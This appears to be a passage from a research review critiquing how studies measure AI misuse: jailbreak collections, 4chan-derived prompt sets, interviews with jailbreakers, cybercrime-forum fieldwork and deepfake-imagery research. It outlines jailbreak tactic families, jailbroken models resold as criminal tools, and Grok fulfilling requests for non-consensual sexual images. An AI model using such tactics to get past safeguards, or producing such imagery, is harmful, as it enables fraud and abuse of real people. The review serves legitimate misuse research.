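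Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The overall success rate is 2.0%. Every item is either low-risk or moderate-risk, yet a second analysis, of 22,152 tests, gives success rates of 11.3% and 16.9% for those two groups. The number of unique vulnerabilities left after filtering is 2,800 in one place and 198 in another.

*PrompTrend* also takes the absence of high-risk items as a sign that severe threats are rare in public communities, but its scoring method makes that absence almost inevitable. Each item gets up to 100 points each for potential harm, sophistication and community engagement, and the risk score is 0.33 times the total. A new post that nobody had reacted to could therefore score at most 66, however dangerous and sophisticated its method, and the top category, "high risk", starts at 67.

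The finding that tactics vary by site is more believable. Psychological tactics made up 52% of the Discord items, role-play 48% of the Reddit items, and technical tactics 67% of the GitHub items. The numbers of items are small, and role-play is hard to distinguish from psychological pressure, but it makes sense that programmers share technical tricks on a site for code. A tester who took prompts only from GitHub would probably overestimate how technical jailbreaking is. The figures don't cover goals, so they can't show whether fraudsters and people who want sexual content prefer different sites.

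### "4chan prompts" from before image generators

Research on image generators has a more basic problem, because some of its best-known "4chan prompts" were never requests to an AI system. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested four image generators with several sets of prompts, including 500 from 4chan. Those 500 come from posts written between June 2016 and July 2017, about five years before the release of Stable Diffusion, one of the four generators.

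The researchers started with 13 million posts. They looked for sentences with the same grammatical structure as the captions in a standard set of photographs and found 59,409. They kept the 2,470 that Google's toxicity detector rated as severely toxic, had Stable Diffusion draw each one, and chose the 500 sentences that best matched the resulting pictures. One of the 500 is a crude complaint about the Trump campaign. Its author was insulting a politician and had no picture in mind.

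Qu and colleagues acknowledge all this. They used the posts because they wanted text by real people that was likely to produce unsafe pictures. They also assembled a set much closer to real attempts, which gave very different results. It contains 404 prompts from Lexica, a website that collects images made with Stable Diffusion and the prompts users typed to get them.

| Prompts | Toxic wording | Unsafe images, average of four generators |
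|---|---|---|
| 500 posts from 4chan | 100% | 15.8% |
| 404 user prompts from Lexica | 1% | 27.7% |
| 30 prompts the researchers built from a template | 3% | 50.6% |
| 500 ordinary photo captions | 0% | 0.5% |

Hardly any of the Lexica prompts were toxic, yet they produced unsafe images nearly twice as often as the 4chan posts did. People who want a disturbing picture describe what should be in it and have no reason to insult anyone. A researcher who used toxic language to find misuse attempts would have discarded 99% of the Lexica set.

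The Lexica prompts aren't a fair sample of attempts either. The researchers found them by searching for 66 keywords, 11 to 17 for each of five kinds of unsafe image, so the balance between sexual, violent and political prompts depends on the keywords they chose. Their "unsafe" label is also broad, because it includes political images. One prompt was for a picture of a smiling Donald Trump holding green emeralds, which few people would call misuse.

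Later researchers have reused the 4chan posts. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) fed the posts to video generators and described them and the Lexica set as "unsafe content generation prompts". The posts also make up 500 of the 1,184 prompts that Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) used in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* to compare diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, with language models that can also generate images.

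The age and origin of the posts affected that comparison. Leng and colleagues looked closely at 50 of them and found that one diffusion model produced damaged images 80% of the time and another 66%. Some were meaningless patches of colour, and others showed the words of the post. The worst language model produced damaged images only 4.5% of the time. The safety classifier passed nearly all the damaged images as safe, so the diffusion models looked safer than they would have if they had understood the text. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with innocent ones, the images were damaged about as often.

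The researchers conclude that diffusion models are worse at understanding complicated language. That seems right, but the test may exaggerate how much this weakness matters in practice. A person who wants a picture and gets a patch of colour will probably reword the request, but the people who wrote these posts were complaining about politics in 2016 and had no chance to reword them. The broader conclusion that the language models produced more unsafe images doesn't depend on the posts, since the researchers found the same pattern in their other four sets of prompts.

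### Pictures from a 4chan board

Pictures people have made with AI are better evidence of use than old posts, if the sample is sound. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) describe a collection of 900 images from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, between April and July 2024, in which they identified 66 unique AI-generated images. Of these, 69.7% showed recognisable people, 28.8% contained racist elements, 28.8% were antisemitic and 9.1% used Nazi imagery.

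More than 800 of the 900 images came from an X account that reposts material from /pol/, and only a little over 100 came directly from threads on the board. Whoever runs the account may well have chosen the most shocking or popular pictures to repost. The threads were also selected, since the researchers used only those labelled "memetic warfare general", where users discuss how to make propaganda with AI. Such threads are very likely to contain a lot of extremist imagery. Threads in which people ask for sexualised pictures of real women would have produced a very different list of themes.

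Gaba and De Cristofaro ran all the images through an AI-image detector and kept the 66 that it rated as artificial with a score above 0.85. That total depends on the threshold and the detector's mistakes, so it isn't a count of AI use on the board either. Even if the 66 had been a random sample, the margin of error around the 28.8% would be about 11 percentage points. A finished picture also shows only that somebody succeeded, not what they typed, how many attempts it took, or what other people asked for and didn't get.

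A more recent benchmark draws on the same board, but its prompts are further removed from what users did. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators will produce hateful scenes in which animals or toys stand in for people. The researchers collected 792 images from /pol/ in the first half of March 2026, without filtering by keyword, and kept the 35 that two reviewers both judged to show a clear hateful scene. They then described each scene, replaced the people with each of five characters (a cat, a rabbit, a fox, a pig and a Labubu doll), and wrote every version in English and Chinese, which gave 350 prompts. Another 300 test items, which involve editing an existing picture, are based on 30 images from Wikimedia Commons and have no connection with 4chan.

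People do use this tactic. Chu and colleagues point to AI-made videos and images on TikTok that use apes to mock Black people, one of which reached 3.9 million views before its removal. The benchmark combines the tactic with scenes from another site and characters the researchers chose. Seven of the eight generators produced a hateful image for at least 94% of the 350 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 did so for 67%. These are serious failures, and a developer can act on them without knowing how common such requests are. But the researchers wrote all 350 prompts and used each of the five characters in 70 of them, so the benchmark can't show how often people on /pol/, or anywhere else, try to make such pictures.

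## Interviews, a survey and fieldwork in cybercrime forums

A post seldom shows who wrote it or why. A jailbreak that asks for a drug recipe could come from someone who wants to make the drug, a security researcher, or a student curious whether the chatbot will answer. Researchers have tried to tell such people apart by interviewing them, surveying ordinary chatbot users, and reading cybercrime forums at length. The motives they found depend heavily on whom they could reach.

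### People who jailbreak for fun

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and lasted almost an hour on average. The researchers first approached the most active members of online discussions about jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. They invited participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

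The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Their employers included Microsoft and Google. They did not agree on a name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, the term the researchers eventually chose. Inie and colleagues define red teaming as a manual team effort to find a model's limits, done without malice. They say it requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

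The study's description of jailbreakers as "without malice" follows partly from how the researchers set it up. They were interested in people who share their methods openly, and they explain that a practice nobody shared openly would fall outside their definition. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity. A fraudster who jailbreaks in private would probably not have appeared in the public discussions where recruiting began, and would have had good reason to decline an interview. The study therefore shows that some people jailbreak without malice, but not what share of all jailbreakers they make up.

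Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it. Many also worried about what AI might do and wanted to show companies and the public how easily the safeguards failed. Others did it for a living, hoped that someone would hire them to do it, or liked the attention. (One had posted a chatbot's rewriting of a pop song in the style of Chaucer, which about 100,000 people saw.)

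Some people treated jailbreaking as a game with well-known targets, such as getting the model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. These players choose a request because the model ought to refuse it, and they have no use for the answer. This is obvious when the request is about raising the dead, but a researcher counting goals in community posts would probably file the methamphetamine request under drugs. That request is still a misuse attempt, because the provider forbids it, but it isn't evidence that the person wanted to make the drug. A collection with many such players will probably overrepresent the subjects that chatbots are famous for refusing.

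The interviews are more useful as a guide to tactics. Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which fall into five families: changing the language or encoding of a request, persuading the model as one would a person, inventing a world with different rules, using fiction or role-play, and a mixed group that includes simply trying again. The first family contains 15 of the 35 techniques but isn't necessarily the most common, because the researchers chose not to count how many people used each technique. They reasoned that a technique counts even if only one person uses it.

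Inie and colleagues stopped at 28 interviews because new ones were adding little to their categories. This suggests good coverage of the tactics that this circle knew, but the circle was small. One participant thought the whole active group on Twitter amounted to a dozen people at most. The members also learned from each other, so interviews could stop producing new tactics long before the researchers had heard of every tactic in use elsewhere. Better evidence of coverage came later, when other researchers built their own lists of tactics from collected prompts, a user study and a hacking competition. Inie and colleagues found that the great majority of the categories in those lists overlapped with theirs.

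Offenders can use the same tactics, since a scammer can copy a template without sharing its author's motives. They may differ from the hobbyists more in persistence. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Someone with money at stake might keep going for longer, or might give up after a minute and use a model without safeguards. Interviews with people who attack models for enjoyment can't show which is more common.

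### A quarter of regular users

Other people have tried too, though usually with less effort than the hobbyists. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* reports a survey of 3,270 UK adults, conducted in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers had full answers from 906 of them after removing those who dropped out, rushed or failed a quality check.

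The researchers first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to get the refused answer anyway. They didn't rely on the word "jailbreak" because many people wouldn't apply it to themselves. Of the 834 people who answered the first question, 351 had met a refusal, and 231 of those had tried to get round one, 114 of them once and 117 several times. The 231 make up about a quarter of the 906 regular users, or 28% of the 834. They are also about two thirds of the people who had met a refusal, so trying again seems to be the normal reaction.

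When asked why they had tried a jailbreak, 129 respondents said they were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information; 103 gave more than one reason. So roughly half of those who tried a jailbreak did so at least partly to get an answer the chatbot had withheld. Interviewees rarely mentioned this motive, and mostly valued the answer as proof that they had succeeded.

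People who wanted the answer weren't necessarily asking for something harmful. One was writing a book and needed a gory scene, and another complained that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent question. The researchers doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for much of this behaviour. They give no breakdown of what people asked for, so we can't tell how many of the 231 wanted help with fraud, sexual content or anything else. Because the questions started from a refusal, the survey also leaves out everyone who asked for something forbidden and got it.

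The sample is probably better than any collection of forum posts, but it isn't random. The 3,270 people closely matched UK adults in age, gender and ethnicity, apart from a shortage of older Asian participants. They may have differed in other ways, since people who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than average. The jailbreakers rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly than the other participants did, so a sample with too many confident users may also contain too many jailbreakers. The researchers' margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points accounts for chance but not for this kind of selection bias. Taken at face value, the results imply that about 9% of UK adults were regular users who had tried a jailbreak by mid-2024.

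The survey also suggests that the interviews underrepresented women. About 32% of the men and 16% of the women surveyed had tried a jailbreak, and women made up 26% of the jailbreakers. In the interviews, 24 of the 28 participants were men. Inie and colleagues had approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part. A researcher who studies only the most visible jailbreakers will probably underestimate the proportion who are women.

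A survey of this size can't reliably find serious offenders. If one regular user in a thousand used chatbots to commit fraud, a sample of 906 would contain about one of them on average, and that person might not admit it. They might also send more forbidden requests in a week than all the curious users together, which matters because the distribution of misuse attempts is measured in requests, not people.

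### Early studies of AI on cybercrime forums

Researchers usually look for offenders in the places where they trade. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums for AI services meant for crime, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of the 13,353 listings advertised such services, for a total of 14 products. The study is known for a total of 212, which also includes 198 public projects that people had made available for free. The researchers traced all of these to eight underlying language models, some of them made by OpenAI.

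Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but never received access to any of them. Other buyers complained on forums that WormGPT's sellers had done the same to them. An advertisement for a criminal chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot exists, and even weaker evidence that anybody commits crimes with it.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, used a security company's AI search tool to study conversations about AI and its malicious uses on cybercrime forums, rather than advertisements. The tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163, from 21 forums ranging from beginners' sites to invitation-only groups. Members were curious about AI but doubted that it worked well or was safe for them to use. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday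 criminal workflows*, WormGPT accounted for 26% of the mentions of criminal AI products and FraudGPT for 18%, and many such products only resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak.

Dupont and colleagues kept about one thread in 78, so their exclusion rules shaped the result. One rule removed discussions about using AI to make pornography. That makes sense in a study of hackers, but it means the 163 remaining threads can't show how common sexual content is compared with fraud or hacking.

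### Fieldwork in the Cambridge collection

In a later and much larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They collected every thread in which at least one post contained a word connected with AI, then kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

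The search that produced the 97,895 threads included the words "model" and "prompt", which people also use when they aren't talking about AI. When software sorted the threads into 122 topics by similarity, the researchers identified 11 as being about AI, while others covered such things as welcoming new members. So 97,895 is not the number of discussions about AI, and certainly not the number of misuse attempts. The researchers also didn't read all of these threads. Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a University of Edinburgh news item about the study, gives a figure of 100 million posts, which is the size of the whole database.

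The researchers saw a great deal of interest in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but very little use of it. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which a bot was willing to discuss crime in general terms. They hardly ever reported that Dark AI had helped them do anything. When one much-publicised product closed, people who said they had developed it wrote that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on a freely available model, and that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. From early 2024, members talked less about Dark AI and more about jailbreaking mainstream models.

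Hughes and colleagues think that much of the interest in criminal chatbots was social. Newcomers to these forums have long bought trivial criminal services and installed hacking software to feel part of the group, and playing with a criminal chatbot serves the same purpose. If that is right, some people on these forums are closer to the hobbyists in the interviews than to working criminals, so researchers can't assume that everyone who posts there is an offender.

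Coding tools were more useful to members, though mainly to those who could already program. They used chatbots to find errors and write routine code, often for ordinary jobs or hobbies. Beginners didn't know what to ask for or how to fix the code they got, and most of them could more easily use the ready-made attack scripts that circulate on the forums. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability, though this doesn't show what the best models could do.

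AI made the most difference in schemes that earn very little per victim or click and so depend on volume. Members used chatbots to fill spam websites with text and collect advertising money, to produce e-books in bulk, and to run social media bots. In romance scams, they used AI to talk to more victims at once, make false identities more convincing, and get fake accounts past identity checks. In 2023, one seller offered AI-made nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each, with a discount for bulk orders. Even in these schemes, members described a lot of manual work, and many complained that too many people were trying the same thing.

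These findings suggest that most collections of test prompts miss some misuse. A person who runs spam websites may ask a chatbot only to expand a paragraph in the same style, and a romance scammer may ask for a warm reply to a message. Neither needs a jailbreak, and the model has no obvious reason to refuse. Such requests will therefore be missing from jailbreak collections, from a survey that asks about refusals, and from benchmarks whose makers remove every request with a plausible innocent use. On a forum, however, people explain what the text is for. This may be the most valuable thing that forums offer, because the purpose often makes the request a misuse attempt and may not appear in the prompt.

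Members who did need jailbreaks found them harder to get over time. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were scarce and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some turned to models they could run on their own computers, which were slower and less capable but never changed, so a jailbreak kept working. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that safeguards prevent large-scale misuse by making it slow and difficult enough for beginners.

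The argument is reasonable, but the jailbreak lifespans come from forum members' complaints, and the researchers didn't test any jailbreaks themselves. The complaints also concern methods that had become public. Providers can read the same forums, so a jailbreak that its inventor keeps private may well last longer than one that thousands of people try on the same day.

### How the choice of threads changed the picture

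No one could read all 97,895 threads, so the researchers chose threads in three ways.

| Sample | Threads | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | At random, spread across forums and over time |
| By topic | 300 | At random, spread across the topics that the software had found |
| By language model | 2,603 | Every thread that a language model linked to AI-assisted coding or hacking |

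For the third sample, the researchers ran a small model on their own machines for four days. They told it to look for "vibe coding" (getting a chatbot to write software from plain-language requests) and "vibe hacking", and to give every thread one of five labels. Four labels covered aspects of these activities, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The model gave the fifth label, "other", to 95,292 threads.

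About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than those in the other samples. But Hughes and colleagues concluded that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. Nearly all of them were about coding, and they missed other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums and that appeared in the random and topic samples.

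Most of this follows from the model's instructions. A thread about writing romance scams with ChatGPT has nothing to do with coding, so a model that followed its instructions would label it "other". In terms of the bias formula, such threads had almost no chance of entering the sample. The 80% figure doesn't measure this omission, because it covers only the threads that the model picked. Those threads made up 2.7% of the collection but 81% of what the researchers read closely. Anyone who simply counted themes across all 3,203 threads would have concluded that cybercriminals use AI mainly to write code.

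The comparison has limits of its own. The researchers report impressions and did not count each use of AI in each sample, so it isn't possible to say how far off the model's picture was. They used one small model and one narrow set of instructions, and they accept that better instructions might have helped. (The model also got nearly all of the finer labels wrong, which better instructions might or might not have fixed.)

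Keyword lists and search questions written by people carry the same risk. Dupont and colleagues began their search with a question about malicious uses of AI, and a tool that answers such a question well will miss spammers who think of their work as marketing.

Random samples avoid this problem but are bad at finding rare things. Suppose one thread in 500 describes a particular use of AI, or about 200 threads in the whole collection. A random sample of 300 threads has a 55% chance of containing none of them. Researchers therefore have to search for examples of rare uses, but they should read at random to learn what is common, because search results can mislead them about that.

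### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The biggest change was in coding. From January 2026, forum members took up Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, as programmers elsewhere were doing, and on most forums AI help with code became normal. Members still used it mainly for ordinary programming tasks within an illegal business, and beginners still struggled. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

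Some newer trades had appeared. Members offered to remove the watermarks that AI companies put on generated images, and swindlers sold other members fake access to Claude. In the earlier threads, the researchers had found almost no discussion of using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, to run a criminal business. Members now discussed agents to some extent, but used them mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Jailbreaks remained a major concern and had become more elaborate, which the researchers again attributed to the providers' efforts to block them.

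By mid-2026, the finding that forum members made little use of AI coding tools no longer held. The researchers stood by their broader conclusion that AI had not transformed the hacking side of cybercrime and that skilled people gained the most from AI.

The evidence for the update is weaker than its total of 575 threads suggests. The researchers combined 548 threads selected by a language model with 100 from a keyword search and 100 from a stratified sample, then removed duplicates. If the model selected 548 of the 575, only 27 (about 5%) came from outside its selection, compared with 19% in the original study. The update therefore relies almost entirely on the kind of sample that the same researchers had called misleading.

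If the model was again selecting for coding, coding would have dominated the 575 threads whether or not members had changed their habits. The rise of Claude is still believable, because a separate count of threads naming it also climbed quickly in early 2026. It is less certain that fraud and spam carried on much as before, because a new use of AI in romance scams could have spread widely in those months while appearing in at most one or two of the threads the researchers read.

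### Would successful offenders keep quiet?

One objection to all forum research is that criminals who find something that works will not tell strangers about it. A forum member made a similar point about a money-making scheme, saying that the few who succeed avoid attention, while most people fail and a few pose as successful experts. The Cambridge collection covers only forums that anyone can join, so it also leaves out invitation-only groups and private chats.

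Hughes and colleagues accept that people may keep some discoveries to themselves, but they doubt that large gains could stay hidden. Cybercrime has become a service industry in which people sell each other tools, guides and support. A method that made hacking easier would be worth selling, and showing it off would bring prestige. The researchers would therefore expect a market for such methods, but they found none for AI tools that run botnets or launch attacks. Forum members did talk at length about AI where it helped, as in spam and romance scams.

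If each person who succeeded with AI had a 1% chance of posting about it, the chance that none of 1,000 successful people posted would be about one in 23,000. With only 20 successful people, it would be 82%. Silence on the forums is therefore good evidence that AI had not made thousands of beginners into capable hackers, but very poor evidence about a few skilled groups. AI providers say they have caught some such groups using their models.

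The reply is also more convincing for some methods than for others. A seller can offer the same software to many customers, but a jailbreak loses its value once the provider notices it, and a fraud scheme pays less when hundreds of people copy it. People with such methods therefore have a reason to stay quiet that someone with a good hacking tool may not have. The use of cloned voices and faked video to defraud companies could be among the most harmful forms of misuse, but the researchers say their data offer little direct insight into it, because it seems to be the work of more professional groups that don't discuss it on open forums.

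Discussion of a method may decline whether the method succeeds or fails. Members discussed the automatic writing of web articles a great deal after ChatGPT came out, and then less and less. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of success, since people stop asking for advice once a method works. Discussion of Dark AI also declined, but in that case they conclude that the products were of little use. Both explanations may well be right, because members reported real results from article writing and almost none from Dark AI. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by reading the threads, since the number of threads fell in both.

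### Counting words on Dread

For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dating from 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large discussion forum reached through the anonymity network Tor. They arranged the communities by stage of a fraud, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the money, and counted matches for 32 expressions connected with AI.

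| Stage | Posts and comments that mention AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills (hacking) | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that communities where people build up knowledge have adopted AI, while those that carry out fraud have hardly used it. They write that AI "saturates" the knowledge-building communities, which is a strong word for 1% of the content. Their conclusion appears to contradict the Cambridge finding that AI matters more in fraud than in hacking.

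The two studies measured different things, though. The Dread figures count mentions of AI, and people who are interested in technology mention it more often. The count includes members of the hacking community arguing about whether ChatGPT can write good code, which isn't misuse, but misses a fraudster who uses ChatGPT to polish a letter to a bank and doesn't name the tool. The kinds of fraud also differ. The Dread communities deal with stolen cards, forged documents and bank accounts, whereas the Cambridge researchers found AI used mainly in romance scams, spam websites and social media bots. None of the nine Dread communities is devoted to those activities.

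The two studies have similar findings on Dark AI. Even on Dread, where members can discuss crime openly, they talked far more about ChatGPT, a mainstream chatbot, than about criminal products. ChatGPT produced 375 matches on the forum, while five criminal products, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, produced 109 in total.

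## One kind of misuse measured on several sites

The Cambridge and Dread studies covered different crimes as well as different forums, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their findings. Non-consensual sexual imagery (AI-made sexual or sexualised pictures of real people who did not agree to them) allows a cleaner comparison, because several teams have measured it in different places. The share of targets who are not public figures ranges from 14% on a site for celebrity videos to 75% of the requests on a 4chan board. These shares would be roughly the same if each place gave a fair sample of this misuse.

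### A site that allowed only celebrities

MrDeepFakes was one of the largest websites for sexual deepfake videos until it closed in May 2025. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the details of its 42,986 public videos in late 2023 and found the names of 3,803 people in them. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, which for people known from social media meant having more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on another large platform. The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, and 271 (14%) fell far short of those numbers.

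The 14% shows how loosely the site enforced its rule. It is poor evidence of how many people wanted videos of private individuals, because anyone who did had a reason to go elsewhere or to ask discreetly. Han and colleagues also read a random sample of 263 paid requests. About 11% did not name the target, although the rules required a name, and in eight the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. Many buyers asked sellers to reply by private message, which the researchers could not see.

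The figure also depends on whom the researchers looked up. Over 40% of the people on the site appeared in a single video, and an unknown person is probably likelier than a film star to appear only once. By checking the half who appeared most often, Han and colleagues probably missed many private individuals, as they acknowledge. (They also note a possible error in the other direction, since some targets may have deleted their social media accounts.)

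### A board without that rule

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies a 4chan board where users ask each other for sexual pictures and videos, usually by posting an ordinary photo of the person they want to see. The board doesn't restrict who the target may be. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,661 threads with 80,366 posts and 49,874 media files.

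Cui and colleagues used software to find the sexual images and then to pick out those that AI had generated or altered, which left 15,902. They checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand and counted all of them because over 98% of those checked were AI-made sexual content. Of the resulting 24,105 images and videos, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. They conclude from this difference that the practice has shifted from public figures to people the users know.

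The 4.7% is doubtful. Cui and colleagues don't explain where it comes from, and Han and colleagues report no such share of non-celebrities. Han and colleagues do report that 95.3% of the 1,942 people they looked up were women, so 4.7% may well be the share of targets who were not women. The better figure for MrDeepFakes is 14%.

Even 14% and 55.8% don't measure the same thing, and correcting for two differences between them widens the gap between the sites. First, Cui and colleagues count anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so their study includes women with 50,000 followers, who fell short of the threshold on MrDeepFakes. With the stricter threshold, the 4chan share would be higher than 55.8%. Second, the 14% is a share of people, while the 55.8% is a share of pictures and videos. The 4chan material shows 2,700 celebrities in about 10,660 items, or about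 four items each. If private individuals appeared in two items each on average, they would make up 71% of the people.

The true share of non-celebrities could be lower because of classification errors. To decide who was a celebrity, the researchers had one AI model examine the face and a second check the answer against the whole picture. The results matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. The true share of non-celebrities would be about 44% if all the errors were celebrities the models failed to recognise, and about 68% if they were all non-celebrities mistaken for celebrities. Missed celebrities seem more likely, because the researchers told the models to name a celebrity only when very confident, and no model can be expected to recognise everyone with 10,000 followers. The evidence that a great many of the items show ordinary people is therefore stronger than the evidence that most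 do.

### Requests, pictures and the people who make them

Cui and colleagues also counted 16,876 requests on the board, 74.8% of which targeted people who were not celebrities. Non-celebrities made up a smaller share of the finished pictures, perhaps because people often post celebrity pictures that nobody requested. The requests reflect the distribution of misuse attempts more closely than the finished pictures do.

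The requests are also imperfect evidence of how people use AI. Users address them to other people, who then use AI, so a request that nobody took up may never have reached an AI system. The researchers could match only 22.6% of requests to an answer, though they matched by comparing faces and so missed some. The board probably also overrepresents demand for images of private individuals, because someone who wants a fake picture of a colleague has to ask for it, while fake videos of film stars are already easy to find. Visitors had watched the videos on MrDeepFakes more than 1.5 billion times by late 2023.

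The people who fulfil requests influence what others ask for. Sixty-one users who posted under a name each shared at least five items, and together they shared 4,981, or 20.7% of the total. The most active posted 780. Since 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, nobody can tell how many people made the rest.

Six of the ten most active providers opened threads with their own conditions. One accepted only Asian women and men who were not celebrities, and others asked for the target's name and relationship to the requester. The five threads with the most requests all belonged to active providers, and requests on the whole board peaked when the most active provider opened a new thread. Cui and colleagues argue that a request board shows more directly than a marketplace whom users want to target. It probably does, but requests in a thread that bans celebrities also reflect the provider's preferences.

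### Why earlier studies saw mostly celebrities

Cui and colleagues describe three visibility biases that led earlier researchers to overlook ordinary targets. The same few celebrities appear repeatedly (the top ten account for 15.7% of the celebrity material), so they are easier to notice than private individuals, who each appear in only a few items. Celebrity material also spreads further. One celebrity appeared in 38 threads, whereas pictures of private individuals rarely left the thread where they started. Finally, journalists report on celebrities, who have the means to respond, while other victims often lack those means or keep quiet to protect their privacy.

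Each bias affects a different kind of study. Repetition distorts studies of the most frequent targets, such as the one by Han and colleagues, but not full counts of pictures. Wider circulation can distort samples from large public sites, and press attention can distort collections of news reports. On MrDeepFakes, however, the simplest explanation for the focus on celebrities is that the site banned deepfakes of anyone else.

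Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the same 4chan board a year earlier and a second forum at the same time. They read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the board, dating from November 2024 to September 2025, and judged that 86.1% were requests for non-consensual sexual imagery. Most of these seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posts often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. This supports the finding by Cui and colleagues without relying on face-recognition software.

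The second forum had a section for AI fakes that allowed only fakes of people who met one of several tests of fame. A researcher who mined that forum in 2025 would have concluded that the targets were celebrities, but would have concluded that most were not if they had mined the 4chan board in the same months. The sites' rules alone can produce such a contrast, even if nothing changes over time.

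There may still have been a real shift, since the tools have changed. In 2023, most makers of fake videos used face-swapping software that required skill and many photographs of the target, which made celebrities easier targets. By 2026, a single photograph was enough. The 4chan data show some signs of this change. Users still share small add-ons that let an image generator reproduce one person's face, and nearly all the explicit ones that Cui and colleagues found were of female celebrities. SDXL, the generator most often used with such add-ons, made 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people.

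This also explains why studies of model-sharing sites find mostly celebrities. Someone who needs only one photograph to make a picture of a classmate has no reason to publish a model of her. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models for depicting particular people on the website Civitai, including 975 uploaded by one user. The researchers located the models through the site's "Celebrity" tag, so the sample was bound to be mostly celebrities, though it included at least one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

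A request system also does not by itself lead people to target private individuals. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted with a reward attached from October 2023 to January 2025. It confirmed 323 as requests to depict a real person, and these disproportionately concerned female celebrities. Only 24 of them came with example images that the site rated as mature. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which presumably kept many such requests off the site.

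The size of the shift is unknown because nobody has used the same method to count private individuals among the targets in an earlier year. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that people were asking for such pictures on the 4chan board when the usual tool was Photoshop, so private individuals may have been common targets there long before AI.

### Public requests to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can call on it in a public thread, where it posts its answer. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected 2,039,067 of these conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They kept the 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of them.

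To approximate a random sample, the researchers had ten accounts open Grok's page of replies at random times each day and save the latest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. Unlike a keyword search, this method doesn't favour any particular wording, but it undersamples busy periods. When Grok replies more often, each conversation drops out of the latest twenty sooner and is less likely to be saved. The method will therefore undercount misuse if it comes in bursts.

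An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations as containing a request for non-consensual sexual imagery that Grok had fulfilled. One of the researchers confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

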